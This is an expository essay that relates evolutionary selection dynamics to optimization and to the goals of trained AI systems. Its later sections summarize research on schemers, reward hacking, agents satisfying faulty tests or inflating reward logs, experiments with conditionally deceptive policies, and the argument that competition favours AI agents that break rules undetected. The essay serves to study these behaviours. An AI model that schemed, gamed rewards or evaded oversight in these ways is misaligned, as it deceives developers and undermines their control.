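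| Mutation step σ | Growth on the narrow peak (height 2) | Growth on the broad peak (height 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

The population ends up on the narrow peak if σ is below about 0.79, and on the broad one if σ is larger. An ideal maximizer of fitness would choose the narrow peak in every row. The exponent d/2 makes the effect much stronger with more dimensions. At σ = 1 in 20 dimensions, the narrow peak would have to be more than 5,000 times as high as the broad one for the population to end up there.

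Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* objects to treating the phrase as the opposite of "survival of the fittest", because robustness to mutation is part of fitness when mutation is frequent. Under that definition, an ideal maximizer of λ would also choose the broad peak at σ = 1. But writing down this objective, like writing down the logarithm of lineage growth, requires knowing how the population reproduces.

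### Experiments with programs and viruses

Claus Wilke and colleagues tested the prediction on digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), they bred two populations from each of 40 ancestors under conditions that differed only in mutation rate, which was four times higher for one population than for the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two programs in each of these pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the advantage shifted from the faster program to the slower one in every pair as the rate increased.

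Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the 12 competitions and confirmed the effect under the original conditions. With 3,600 individuals, the original switch point had averaged about 1.4 mutations per genome per copy. When Comas and colleagues randomized the programs' initial priorities for processor time, the average rose to about 2.0, and one pair no longer showed a clear pattern. In all but one case, the switch point was above the error threshold, a critical mutation rate in Eigen's theory, so they warn against extrapolating these results to natural viruses.

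A laboratory can push a virus's mutation rate above its natural level, though. In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) grew two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, A and B, for about 100 generations in the same kind of cells. They measured the fitness of 1,000 clones from each. Population A contained the fittest clones but also many very unfit ones, while B's clones clustered around intermediate values.

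In direct competition, A outgrew B. Sanjuán and colleagues then added 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations. B did better against A as the dose rose, and won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A different mutagen had a similar effect. At the highest doses, 5-fluorouracil cut the maximum amount of virus a thousandfold, so the experiment covered conditions close to lethal for the virus.

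To check that B was more robust, they started 24 lines from each virus and kept them so small for 25 generations that selection could hardly remove harmful mutations. Fitness fell more in A's lines. A harmful mutation reduced fitness by an estimated average of 44% in A and 6% in B, and the rate of such mutations did not differ significantly. Sequencing showed that B still carried more mutations than A after treatment, which is evidence against the explanation that B won by keeping the mutagen out of its genome. The experiment compares only one pair of viruses, which differed at 54 positions in their genomes. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes a similar reversal in viroids, tiny RNAs that infect plants, where ultraviolet light favoured the slower but more robust of two species.

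Neural networks can show the same pattern if they reproduce. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024), networks copied themselves with a high mutation rate, and lethal mutations became rarer as the population evolved.

### When chance decides which mutations spread

The selection-mutation model assumes a very large population. In a small one, random variation in who leaves offspring, which biologists call genetic drift, can outweigh a small difference in fitness. Suppose one mutant appears in a population of N otherwise identical individuals, and the logarithm of its fitness is s higher than theirs. The geneticist Motoo Kimura's formula, in the version that *Influence of mutation bias and hydrophobicity on the substitution rates* uses, gives the chance that its descendants take over:

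$$P(s) = \frac{1 - e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-Ns}}$$

In a population of N = 100, a mutation that raises fitness by 1% has a 1.6% chance of taking over, a neutral one has a 1% chance, and one that lowers fitness by 1% has a 0.6% chance. With N = 10,000, the beneficial mutation has a 1% chance and the harmful one has almost none. The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* gives the usual rule of thumb that selection can act on a fitness difference s only if N times the size of s is at least 1.

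Now suppose mutations are so rare that each one takes over or disappears before the next arises. The whole population then moves from genotype to genotype. Kimura's formula implies that P(s) is $e^{(N-1)s}$ times P(−s). If mutation is equally likely in both directions, the fraction of time that the population spends at a genotype of fitness f is therefore proportional to $f^{\,N-1}$. If W genotypes share that fitness, their combined weight is $W f^{\,N-1}$, and its logarithm is

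$$(N-1)\ln f + \ln W$$

Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that this is mathematically the same as the balance between energy and entropy in physics. They call the evolutionary counterpart of free energy "free fitness". The logarithm of fitness corresponds to minus the energy, and *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* explains that population size corresponds to the inverse of temperature. A small population therefore behaves like a hot system and drifts among the many mediocre genotypes, while a large one stays near the best. Sella and Hirsh also found that harmful and beneficial mutations take over equally often at equilibrium, which contradicts a basic principle of an established theory of molecular evolution.

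Suppose one genotype has fitness 1.01 and 1,000 others have fitness 1. A population of 100 spends 0.3% of its time at the best genotype, a population of 695 spends about half, and a population of 1,000 spends about 95%. The ideal maximizer chooses the best genotype in all three cases.

The number of genotypes usually grows quickly as fitness falls below a peak. In a DNA sequence of 75 letters where each position contributes separately to fitness, there is one best sequence, but 225 sequences differ from it by one letter and 24,975 differ by two. Kinney (2026), in *Mount Fuji's stubby peak*, studied such landscapes, including one he fitted to measurements of a 75-letter stretch of bacterial DNA, and found that the number of genotypes grows very rapidly just below the maximum and more slowly further down. If each wrong letter lowers fitness by 1%, a population of 100 typically has only about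 35 of the 75 best letters, and its fitness is about two thirds of the maximum. A population of 1,000 has all 75 about 99% of the time.

Small populations don't simply evolve toward gentle slopes, however. In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami (2017) evolved 100 populations of 100 digital organisms and 100 populations of 10,000, each for 100,000 generations. They then tested every possible single mutation of the most common program in each population.

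| Median result | Populations of 100 | Populations of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness reached | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| Neutral mutations | 40% | 26% |
| Mutations costing less than 5% of fitness | 11% | 31% |
| Non-lethal mutations costing 5% or more | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Lethal mutations | 33% | 37% |

The small populations had settled on roughly flat-topped fitness peaks, where many mutations had no effect and few were slightly harmful. Selection in a small population can remove very harmful mutations but not slightly harmful ones, so a small population on a gentle slope gradually loses fitness. When LaBar and Adami put each program into ten new populations of 50, fitness fell by a median of 1% for programs from small populations and 6% for those from large ones. They stress that small populations ended up on robust peaks because they could not stay on the others, not because robust programs outcompeted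 fragile ones.

Breadth means different things under frequent mutation and under drift. When mutation is frequent, a lineage tolerates small harmful effects more easily than large ones, but in a small population the small effects are the more dangerous. *Effects of Population Size and Mutation Rate* (Elena, Wilke and colleagues, 2007) found that in 160 populations of digital organisms, robustness to mutation tended to increase with the mutation rate and decrease with population size.

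### Noisy gradient descent

Many machine-learning researchers believe that noisy training also leads to broad regions. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that neural networks work better on new data if training ends in a flat minimum, a place where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss (the error that training minimizes). People often conflate two claims that have since grown out of this proposal: that stochastic gradient descent finds flat minima, and that flat minima generalize better.

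A simple model supports the first claim. Let the learning rate α be small, and let the noise from random batches have the same variance v in every direction and at every point. After long enough, the probability of finding the weights at a particular point w is proportional to

$$e^{-L(w)/T}, \qquad T = \frac{\alpha v}{2}$$

where L is the loss. This has the same form as Sella and Hirsh's result, with the loss in place of minus log fitness, and T in place of one over the population size. With α = 0.01 and v = 1, T is 0.005. If one basin is ten times as wide as another in two directions, training spends more time in the wide basin as long as its loss is no more than 0.023 higher. If it is ten times as wide in 100 directions, the loss can be 1.15 higher.

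In this respect, noisy gradient descent is more like a small population than an ideal maximizer. But the model describes where training would end up after crossing between basins many times. A real run may stop long before that, and its batch noise varies with direction and location in parameter space.

Step size can also rule out sharp minima, even without noise. Near a minimum with curvature h, each gradient step of size α multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − αh. If h is greater than 2/α, the distance grows and training cannot stay there. With α = 0.1, this rules out minima with a curvature above 20. Step size doesn't create a preference among minima below that limit.

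Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, compare evolution directly with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Their algorithm tries random changes to a network's weights and keeps the best. Their proof that this matches SGD assumes small steps and an unlimited number of tries. They calculate that in more than about 100 dimensions it is unrealistic to expect even one random change within 30 degrees of the gradient. But with 20 tries per step, the method trained a network of 9,854 weights to recognize handwritten digits with over 60% accuracy after 800 steps. The best of 20 random directions in that many dimensions is typically about 89 degrees from the gradient, so the method made progress under conditions far from those the proof assumes.

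They also tested generalization by training networks on eight of the ten digits and then revealing the other two. Networks at flatter minima did no better on the new digits and learned them no faster, but they coped better with corrupted images. Kucharavy and colleagues interpret flatness as redundancy that, like the redundancy in a robust genome, protects against errors without helping with new tasks. This is plausible, but they got the flat minima partly by deleting random parts of the input during training, which would teach a network to handle corrupted images even if flatness played no role.

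### What counts as flat

In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that ordinary measures of flatness depend on how one writes down the network. For example, suppose a network with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by ab and has loss (ab − 1)²/2. Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum, and all these pairs compute the same function. The largest curvature at each minimum is a² + b², which is 2 at a = b = 1 but about 100 at a = 10 and b = 0.1. The sharp minimum still generalizes exactly as well as the flat one.

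Researchers can reduce the problem by rescaling each layer before they measure flatness, as Kucharavy and colleagues did. The objection weakens the claim about generalization more than the claim about where training goes. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 can't stay at a = 10 and b = 0.1, because the curvature there exceeds 2/0.05 = 40. Mutation sets the scale in a population, as the learning rate does in gradient descent. A peak is broad if typical mutants still do well on it, whatever coordinates a biologist uses.

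### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy is an optimizer that engineers use when they can't or don't want to compute gradients. It makes many copies of a model, adds random noise ε to the weights of each, scores the copies and moves the original towards the noise that scored well. For normally distributed noise with variance σ² in every direction,

$$\nabla_w\,E\big[f(w+\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,E\big[f(w+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

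so the procedure follows the gradient of the average score around w. Its objective is still fixed, but it is a blurred version of the original.

On the two peaks from the earlier table, noise of σ = 1 gives an average score of 1.00 at the top of the narrow peak and 0.99 at the top of the broad one. At σ = 2, the averages are 0.40 and 0.96. A population would already favor the broad peak at σ = 1, because its mutations accumulate over generations, whereas an evolution strategy restarts from a single set of weights at each step. An evolution strategy is also a local optimizer, so if it starts on the narrow peak and the broad one is far away, it stays on the narrow peak even at σ = 2.

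Averaging the successful changes, as evolution strategies do, brings the update closer to the gradient, because the small components along the gradient add up while the rest partly cancel. With 20 copies and 9,854 weights, the cosine of the angle to the gradient is about 0.045 for the weighted average and 0.019 for the best single change. Kucharavy and colleagues argue that averaging is probably unnecessary because the successful changes point in unrelated directions. But nearly all random directions are almost at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the changes would look unrelated even when averaging helps.

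An engineer can fine-tune a language model with a policy gradient or an evolution strategy. The policy gradient samples different answers from one model and raises that model's average reward. The evolution strategy samples different weights and raises the average reward of a group of models with similar weights, though the engineer normally deploys only the one at the center.

How much this difference matters depends on the size of the noise. Suppose the reward falls off as a bell curve in 1,000 directions and is constant in the rest. Noise of 1% of the peak's width in each direction lowers the average reward at the top by about 5%, so the evolution strategy optimizes almost the same objective as gradient training. Noise of 10% lowers it by more than 99%, and a peak twice as broad in those directions would then have a higher average reward even if it were only a fortieth as high. One could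 test which case applies to a real language model by training it to the same reward with both methods, adding equal noise to the weights and comparing how much reward each version loses.

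## From the selection criterion to the goals of a trained AI system

An engineer who trains a model usually knows the reward function and can measure how much reward the model earns. This isn't enough to establish the model's goal, because a model can earn the same reward by pursuing different goals. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse kept going to the corner. Going to the cheese and going to the upper right had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the reward could not have favored one goal over the other.

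### One training run as selection among behaviours

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat a training run as selection inside a single model. The competing types are "cognitive patterns", computations in the network that influence its actions, and a pattern's degree of influence corresponds to a type's share of a population. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever its camera shows some. If reaching for rubbish earns high reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits that led to it, and the pattern gains influence over the robot's behaviour.

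In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favours whichever actions it predicts will lead to some result. The word describes how the system chooses, without implying that any part of the network looks like a goal.

Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a grade from another AI system. Some of the tests contain mistakes, so an agent that only wants correct code earns less than one that also satisfies the faulty tests. Other motives earn reward indirectly. For example, an agent might want the log file to show a high reward. This motive gains no influence if the agent can edit the file without affecting the reward used in training. Otherwise, the agent's best option is to pass the tests, which strengthens the motive. A motive's fitness can therefore depend on what the agent is able to do.

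Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motives that could all produce the highest-scoring behaviour:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal, and seek selection because influence after deployment would help them reach it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives, such as pleasing the user and passing the tests, that together score well on the training tasks.

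The differences appear in new situations. Developers sometimes run "honest tests", in which they really do offer high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker takes the offer even if it knows the developers will then try to train the behaviour away, while a fitness-seeker that cares about keeping its influence declines. After deployment, a schemer will probably try to gain power, since power is useful for almost any long-term goal. A kludge might carry on much as it did in training or do something quite different, depending on its motives.

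If all three earn the same reward on every training task, the reward is no evidence about which of them the system has, so it doesn't change the odds between them. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore give a large role to what they call implicit priors, meaning everything besides selection that makes a motive more or less likely. One reason to expect scheming is that many different long-term goals lead to it. But a schemer has to work out each time why reward serves its goal, and training may favour systems that skip this reasoning. A schemer might also lose its original goal through disuse if it never needs to do anything in training but earn reward.

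When training introduces a new kind of task, a system made up of a kludge of narrow habits may have none that fits, but a system that wants reward can work out what will score well. Training on varied tasks should therefore strengthen the desire for reward. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one narrow motive for each may be enough to score well.

A motive can also survive without being the fittest. Many current models probably finish training without trying some forms of reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers did not intend) that would have been rewarded. This is a limitation of local optimizers, and it gives the developers' intended motives a better chance than their fitness would suggest. Developers also test a model before release and change its training if they dislike the results, which selects against a pure reward-seeker that reveals its motive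 in an honest test.

The moderator who promoted *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* on the AI Alignment Forum objected that it leaves out reflection, which may be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. Mallen has since agreed and thinks reflection might even be the dominant influence. A system that reasons about its own goals could revise them for reasons unrelated to the reward those goals earned, and selection on behaviour does not predict how it would revise them.

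### Training on a mixture of policies

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its initial training text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, later training partly resembles selection among existing types. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built small models in which such selection is visible.

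They start from an idealized model that acts on policy i with probability $w_i$. Let $r_i$ be that policy's average reward on the training tasks and $\bar R$ the average across all policies. The probabilities come from a softmax of adjustable scores $\eta_i$, so ordinary gradient ascent gives the policy-gradient equation from earlier, with whole policies in place of single actions. Barzdukas and colleagues prove for any number of policies what the earlier examples with three actions illustrated:

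- Concentration: the probability of every policy that earns less than the maximum goes to zero.
- Amplification: if two policies tie for the maximum, the one that starts out more common keeps gaining on the other.

The proof of amplification uses the variables $v_i = e^{-\eta_i}$, which are smaller for more common policies. They change according to

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{\bar R - r_i}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{\eta_j}$$

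Two policies with equal reward have the same right-hand side, so the difference $v_j - v_i$ stays at some constant c. The ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} = \frac{v_j}{v_i} = 1 + \frac{c}{v_i}$$

If i is the more common policy, c is positive. The ratio then rises throughout training, because $v_i$ falls while any worse policy remains.

In the equations of Barzdukas and colleagues, the more common of two equally good policies eventually displaces the other completely, though they leave this question open. The changes in the scores always add up to zero, so the product of all the $v_i$ is constant. As the worse policies disappear, their $v_i$ grow without limit, so the smallest $v_i$ must go to zero. Suppose two equally good policies start at 50% and 30%, and a worse one at 20%. When the worse policy has fallen to about 5%, the other two have 67% and 29%, and when it has fallen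 to 0.04%, they have 93% and 7%. Under the replicator equation, they would have ended at 62.5% and 37.5%.

A modest lead before training can therefore decide which of two equally rewarded policies survives, and so how the model behaves outside training. The equations only roughly describe what happens in a real network, where policies share parameters and training can change the policies themselves.

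#### Alice and Bob

For the main experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues used Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model from Google, and a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each prompt began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", but the questions were the same under both. One policy, Alice, answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. The other, Bob, does the reverse. Each policy gives its name before it answers, so the researchers could see which one was active.

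They first trained the model to imitate 1,500 example answers, split equally between the two policies, after which it answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. They then applied reinforcement learning on 480 questions under label A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of a particular name. The probability of answering as Alice rose to almost 1. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. Training under label B instead produced the same pattern with the names and labels swapped.

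Larger models behaved the same way. These are averages over five runs:

| Model | Accuracy under A, before and after training on A | Accuracy under B, before and after training on A |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0% to 63.0% | 40.4% to 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% to 79.1% | 38.5% to 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% to 65.0% | 34.5% to 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% to 91.8% | 44.3% to 0% |

In the first model, accuracy under label A rose by little more than half when Alice's probability doubled, though one would expect it to double too. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to measuring accuracy only on the model's most probable answer, which magnifies small imbalances between Alice and Bob. When they sampled answers randomly in preliminary runs, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

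The reinforcement learning contained no questions under label B, so the model was never rewarded for refusing them. Refusal spread because it was part of the same policy as answering under label A. In the Price equation, a trait's average changes with its covariance with fitness, and here the two were perfectly correlated.

#### Variations and larger mixtures

The researchers then changed one feature at a time. In one version, the unhelpful policy gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. Accuracy under label B fell from 40% to 15%. It probably stayed above zero because the model sometimes got the answer wrong and the shift happened to correct it. In another version, they removed the labels and used two question sets, one on science and one on reading comprehension. Training on the reading questions raised accuracy on them from 17% to 34% and reduced accuracy on the science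 questions from 37% to 0%.

They also replaced the names with languages, with one policy reasoning in English and the other in Chinese. They trained only under label B, where the Chinese-reasoning policy answered correctly, and rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy under label B rose from 38% to 87%. Under label A, the share of answers with Chinese reasoning rose from 40% to 95%, and accuracy fell from 55% to 11%.

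A larger experiment used six labels and twenty policies. Each policy answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Training covered labels A, D and F. Only one policy answered under all three, and the next best answered under two. The best policy's probability rose to 1. Accuracy reached about 60% under the trained labels and fell to zero under the rest.

The last experiment concerned models that developers keep updating on recent tasks. The labels were years, and the three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. After the initial training, the 2024 policy was active 78% of the time. Training on 2025 questions made the 2025 policy active 81% of the time, and further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. The 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward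 on 2025 questions, but they had made up 15% and 5% of the initial training examples, so one would expect training on those questions to favor the 2025 policy. Still, a single experiment is weak evidence for amplification in particular.

Barzdukas and colleagues wanted to illustrate a worry about deceptive models, which behave well on tasks they recognize as training and pursue other goals elsewhere. Their experiment shows that reinforcement learning can improve performance on one set of tasks while ruining it on another that needs the same skills, and their models don't need to plan or intend anything for this to happen. But the researchers put the policies into the models by hand and made them easy to recognize, and they found it difficult to relax several of the artificial features at once. The experiment does not address how often ordinary training produces a mixture containing such policies.

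### The analogy with human evolution

Before such experiments existed, many arguments about the goals of trained systems relied on human evolution. Kaj Sotala describes the usual version in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, then argues against it. According to this argument, evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness, yet humans don't explicitly pursue it. For example, they use contraception. So even if developers optimize an AI for human values, we shouldn't expect it to explicitly pursue them. AI researchers call a mismatch between a system's goals and its training objective inner misalignment.

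Sotala mainly objects to the claim that evolution optimized for fitness. He imagines a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. The gene for colour has a light and a dark allele, and the light one starts at a frequency of 60%. The breeder lets all the moths with two light alleles reproduce, three quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark ones. The light allele's frequency rises to 67.5%, which makes it about 1.4 times as fit as the dark one. But the breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness values only measure how strong that selection was. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this reading by showing that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four major definitions. This explains why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

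In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark moths did better when soot covered English cities, and light ones did better again once the air was cleaner. Bacteria that make a poison and its antidote can spread until all their neighbours are immune. Making the poison then wastes resources, so selection removes it. By contrast, a developer who trains an AI to classify pictures keeps the criterion constant. Sotala concludes that evolution is weak evidence that an AI would keep pursuing what it was trained for.

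Sotala also doubts that human behaviour has drifted so far from what evolution favoured. People limited family size long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide, and in one survey 78% of respondents had children or wanted them. A critic replied that almost any man could have hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, yet hardly anyone does. Sotala answered that sperm banks did not exist while humans evolved, so evolution never selected for using them. But the critic can accept this explanation, since it also gives a reason to expect a trained system to ignore new ways of achieving its training objective.

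A commenter on Sotala's essay argues that animals in a cold place are under selection for long fur, but also for "long fur if it is cold, short fur otherwise" and for fitness in general. These descriptions differ only in conditions the animals haven't met, so even someone who meant to select for fitness itself could not have selected any differently. Which version evolves depends on how complex it is to build and maintain, and a dragonfly's brain is too small to represent fitness at all. By the same reasoning, training an AI on human values will produce the simplest way of matching those values on the training data.

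This reply seems right, and it weakens the contrast between evolution and training. Sotala is correct that evolution has no fixed objective when fitness depends on the population or when the environment changes. But a constant reward would not have determined whether the mouse learned to seek cheese or corners.

Another problem with the analogy is that one can describe evolution's supposed objective in many ways. The history of life so far would look the same if selection had favoured copies of DNA, copies of anything that works like DNA, or simply continued existence. If people someday uploaded their minds to computers, they would fail by the first standard and perhaps succeed greatly by the last. So how misaligned humans are with evolution depends partly on which description one picks.

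*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* defends the analogy by separating two claims. The first, which should be uncontroversial, is that people don't literally optimize for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The second, which needs its own arguments, is that the future would not be very good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. Sotala makes a similar distinction in the discussion. He accepts that a system's behaviour may drift by some unknown amount in new conditions, but rejects the view that evolution shows the drift will be catastrophic by default.

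#### Is evolution like training at all?

Pope (2023) makes a more basic objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. Supporters of the idea point out that human civilization developed in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

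Pope explains this by saying that evolution works on two levels. Genes set up a brain, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. At two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while evolution makes one. Other animals lose nearly all of this learning at death, but human culture preserves some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model directly, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and then making one small adjustment, so he sees no comparable reserve of untapped progress.

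He applies the same distinction to goals. In an ordinary case of misgeneralization, a developer trains a system in one environment and then uses it in another. But each person's brain learns from scratch in the world it is born into, rather than learning in the ancestral environment and then moving to the modern one. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two training runs of the same system on different data.

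Pope's distinction is a good reason not to use human history to estimate how far an AI's goals will drift. But part of the analogy still holds, because the tastes and drives that guide a brain's learning evolved in the ancestral environment and now operate in a new one. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer who tests many reward functions in one environment, then uses the best to train new systems in another. The experiment with Alice and Bob is better evidence than evolution for the narrower claim that a system can do well in training and badly elsewhere, because it is an actual case of training.

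### Selection for profit

A similar inference, common in economics, is that a competitive market will eventually be full of firms that maximize profit, whatever their founders wanted. Abram Demski rejects this inference, citing some of the same reasons why organisms don't maximize fitness.

In economic theory, a firm maximizes profit by setting its price where selling one more unit would add as much to revenue as to cost. Real companies usually add a markup to their cost, partly because they don't know how demand responds to price. Suppose a product costs 20 to make and 100 − p people buy it at price p. Profit is highest at a price of 60, where it is 1,600. A firm that always charges three times its cost also sets a price of 60, so competition on profit favors neither firm. If the cost rises to 40, the profit-maximizing firm charges 70 and earns 900, but the other firm charges 120 and sells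 nothing.

Demski also points out that firms only have to cover their costs to survive. Airlines earned an average margin of 0.8% in the second half of the twentieth century, then lost more in the following decade than they had made in those fifty years. Growing markets create new ways to make a living and remove inefficient ones. Buyers and firms also shape what the market rewards, much as trees create a forest that other species adapt to.

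How far this argument holds depends on how strong the competition is and which firms compete. Selection favours profit maximizers in Blume and Easley's model of firms that reinvest their earnings, but only because some firms in the model already maximize profit. Demski's claim is largely about why such firms may be rare.

### Selection theorems

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes a research programme to replace such analogies with proofs. A selection theorem describes the structure of the agents that natural selection, AI training or a market will tend to produce in a broad class of environments. This structure includes whether an agent has a model of the world, what form its goals take and how these parts connect. One of Wentworth's examples is the Kelly rule, which describes the bets of the investors who end up with most of the wealth.

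*Understanding Selection Theorems* illustrates the idea with cleaning robots. One robot prefers a polished floor until it has applied the polish, then prefers an unpolished one, so it keeps adding and removing polish. Another ranks the possible states of the room consistently, so it finishes the job and moves on. A developer who keeps the robots that clean best will end up with robots that have consistent rankings, even without selecting for consistency directly.

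Coherence theorems generalize this. They assume that selection favours agents that gather some interchangeable resource, such as money, and that every action is a bet that risks some of the resource for a chance to gain more. Under these assumptions, an agent whose choices don't maximize the expected value of any utility function does worse than another available agent. This seems to imply that selection will produce utility maximizers.

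Wentworth acknowledges that a selection theorem may describe only the optima, without mentioning selection. To apply such a theorem, we also have to assume that the better strategy will win, all else being equal. That assumption can fail, as it does when dominated strategies survive when people choose from a list, or when local optimizers stop at a lower peak.

We also can't infer how an agent works internally from the conclusion that it behaves like a utility maximizer. The firm with a fixed markup behaved like a profit maximizer until its costs changed. A kludge that makes the right choice on every bet offered in training satisfies the theorem for those bets, but the theorem doesn't predict what it will choose on other bets.

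Many coherence theorems also make the demanding, implicit assumption that the agent has no internal state. Wentworth considers agents with internal state, which can act like a committee that accepts a trade only if no member objects. Such an agent might keep whichever of two houses it already owns, refusing to swap in either direction even for a small payment. No single ranking explains both refusals, yet the agent never makes a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Wentworth thinks such problems are the main reason that existing coherence theorems fail for real agents, especially humans. A reader who returned to the programme a couple of years later had seen little new research on it.

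The concentration and amplification results go further than a proof about optima, which could show only that the surviving policy is one of those that earn the most reward. Because Barzdukas and colleagues model the search itself, as gradient ascent on softmax scores, they can also show which of the tied policies gains on the others, and that this depends on where training starts. But their theorem covers only this learning rule and policies that never change.

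## Competition among AI systems and the AI with a fixed goal

Selection among AI systems continues after training ends, and some writers conclude that this competition will shape the systems whatever goals their developers gave them.

### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks set out the best-known version of this argument in 2023. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection:

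- Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
- Retention: offspring resemble their parents.
- Differential spread: some variants leave more copies than others.

These conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply to software. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich summarize why Hendrycks thinks AI development meets them: there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy certain features from one system to the next.

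To predict which traits will spread, Hendrycks adds to the three conditions the premise that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. He calls an AI selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by other males, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon be outcompeted. Altruism does evolve between relatives and between partners who can repay each other, but Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would make advanced AIs altruistic towards humans.

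Hendrycks's argument also requires selection to be stronger than the developers' intentions. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also commit profitable crimes that nobody would notice. If it earns more, other companies will feel pressure to relax their rules, so a few careful developers can't prevent this. He adds that AI generations might last minutes instead of decades, which would let selection work very quickly.

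Comparing the two agents this way assumes that nobody reacts to the difference between them. In the earlier model of two competing firms, a firm's goal changed how its rival played if the rival could see that goal. Customers who can tell the agents apart may likewise prefer the law-abiding one, which would put the agent with the looser rule at a disadvantage.

### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, retention and differential spread, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet people have used it to produce many kinds of dog that are meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish. A dog that attacks people is often killed or kept from breeding, so aggression lowers its fitness. The same process produced fighting dogs, because their breeders wanted aggression.

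On this view, Hendrycks's argument relies on two meanings of "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions cover any selection, including selection by a breeder. The premise that selection makes creatures selfish comes from the wild, where nobody chooses the winners. Hendrycks considers the distinction in an appendix and sets it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection can occur either way, but they think the distinction is crucial to which traits spread.

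They also argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. AI development differs from the typical biological case in several ways:

| Dimension | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mostly small, random changes | Deliberate changes, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a few parents, so lineages form a branching tree | Also from competitors, so lineages become tangled |
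| Path through the fitness landscape | Gradual | Large leaps |
| Selection | No one chooses | People choose, with some foresight |

Godfrey-Smith's other dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent agents direct both the variation and the selection.

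Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this standard, AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed with other models in the wild. Domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe, though, since an army could breed them for lethality.

Market competition can produce results that no company intended, but Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless competition is not blind selection and need not favour selfish AIs. Their case is strongest for traits that buyers notice and care about. Buyers select for what they want, which may differ from what is good for everyone else. A dog's owner has to live with the dog, but a company that buys an AI to write advertisements keeps the profits when the advertisements mislead other people.

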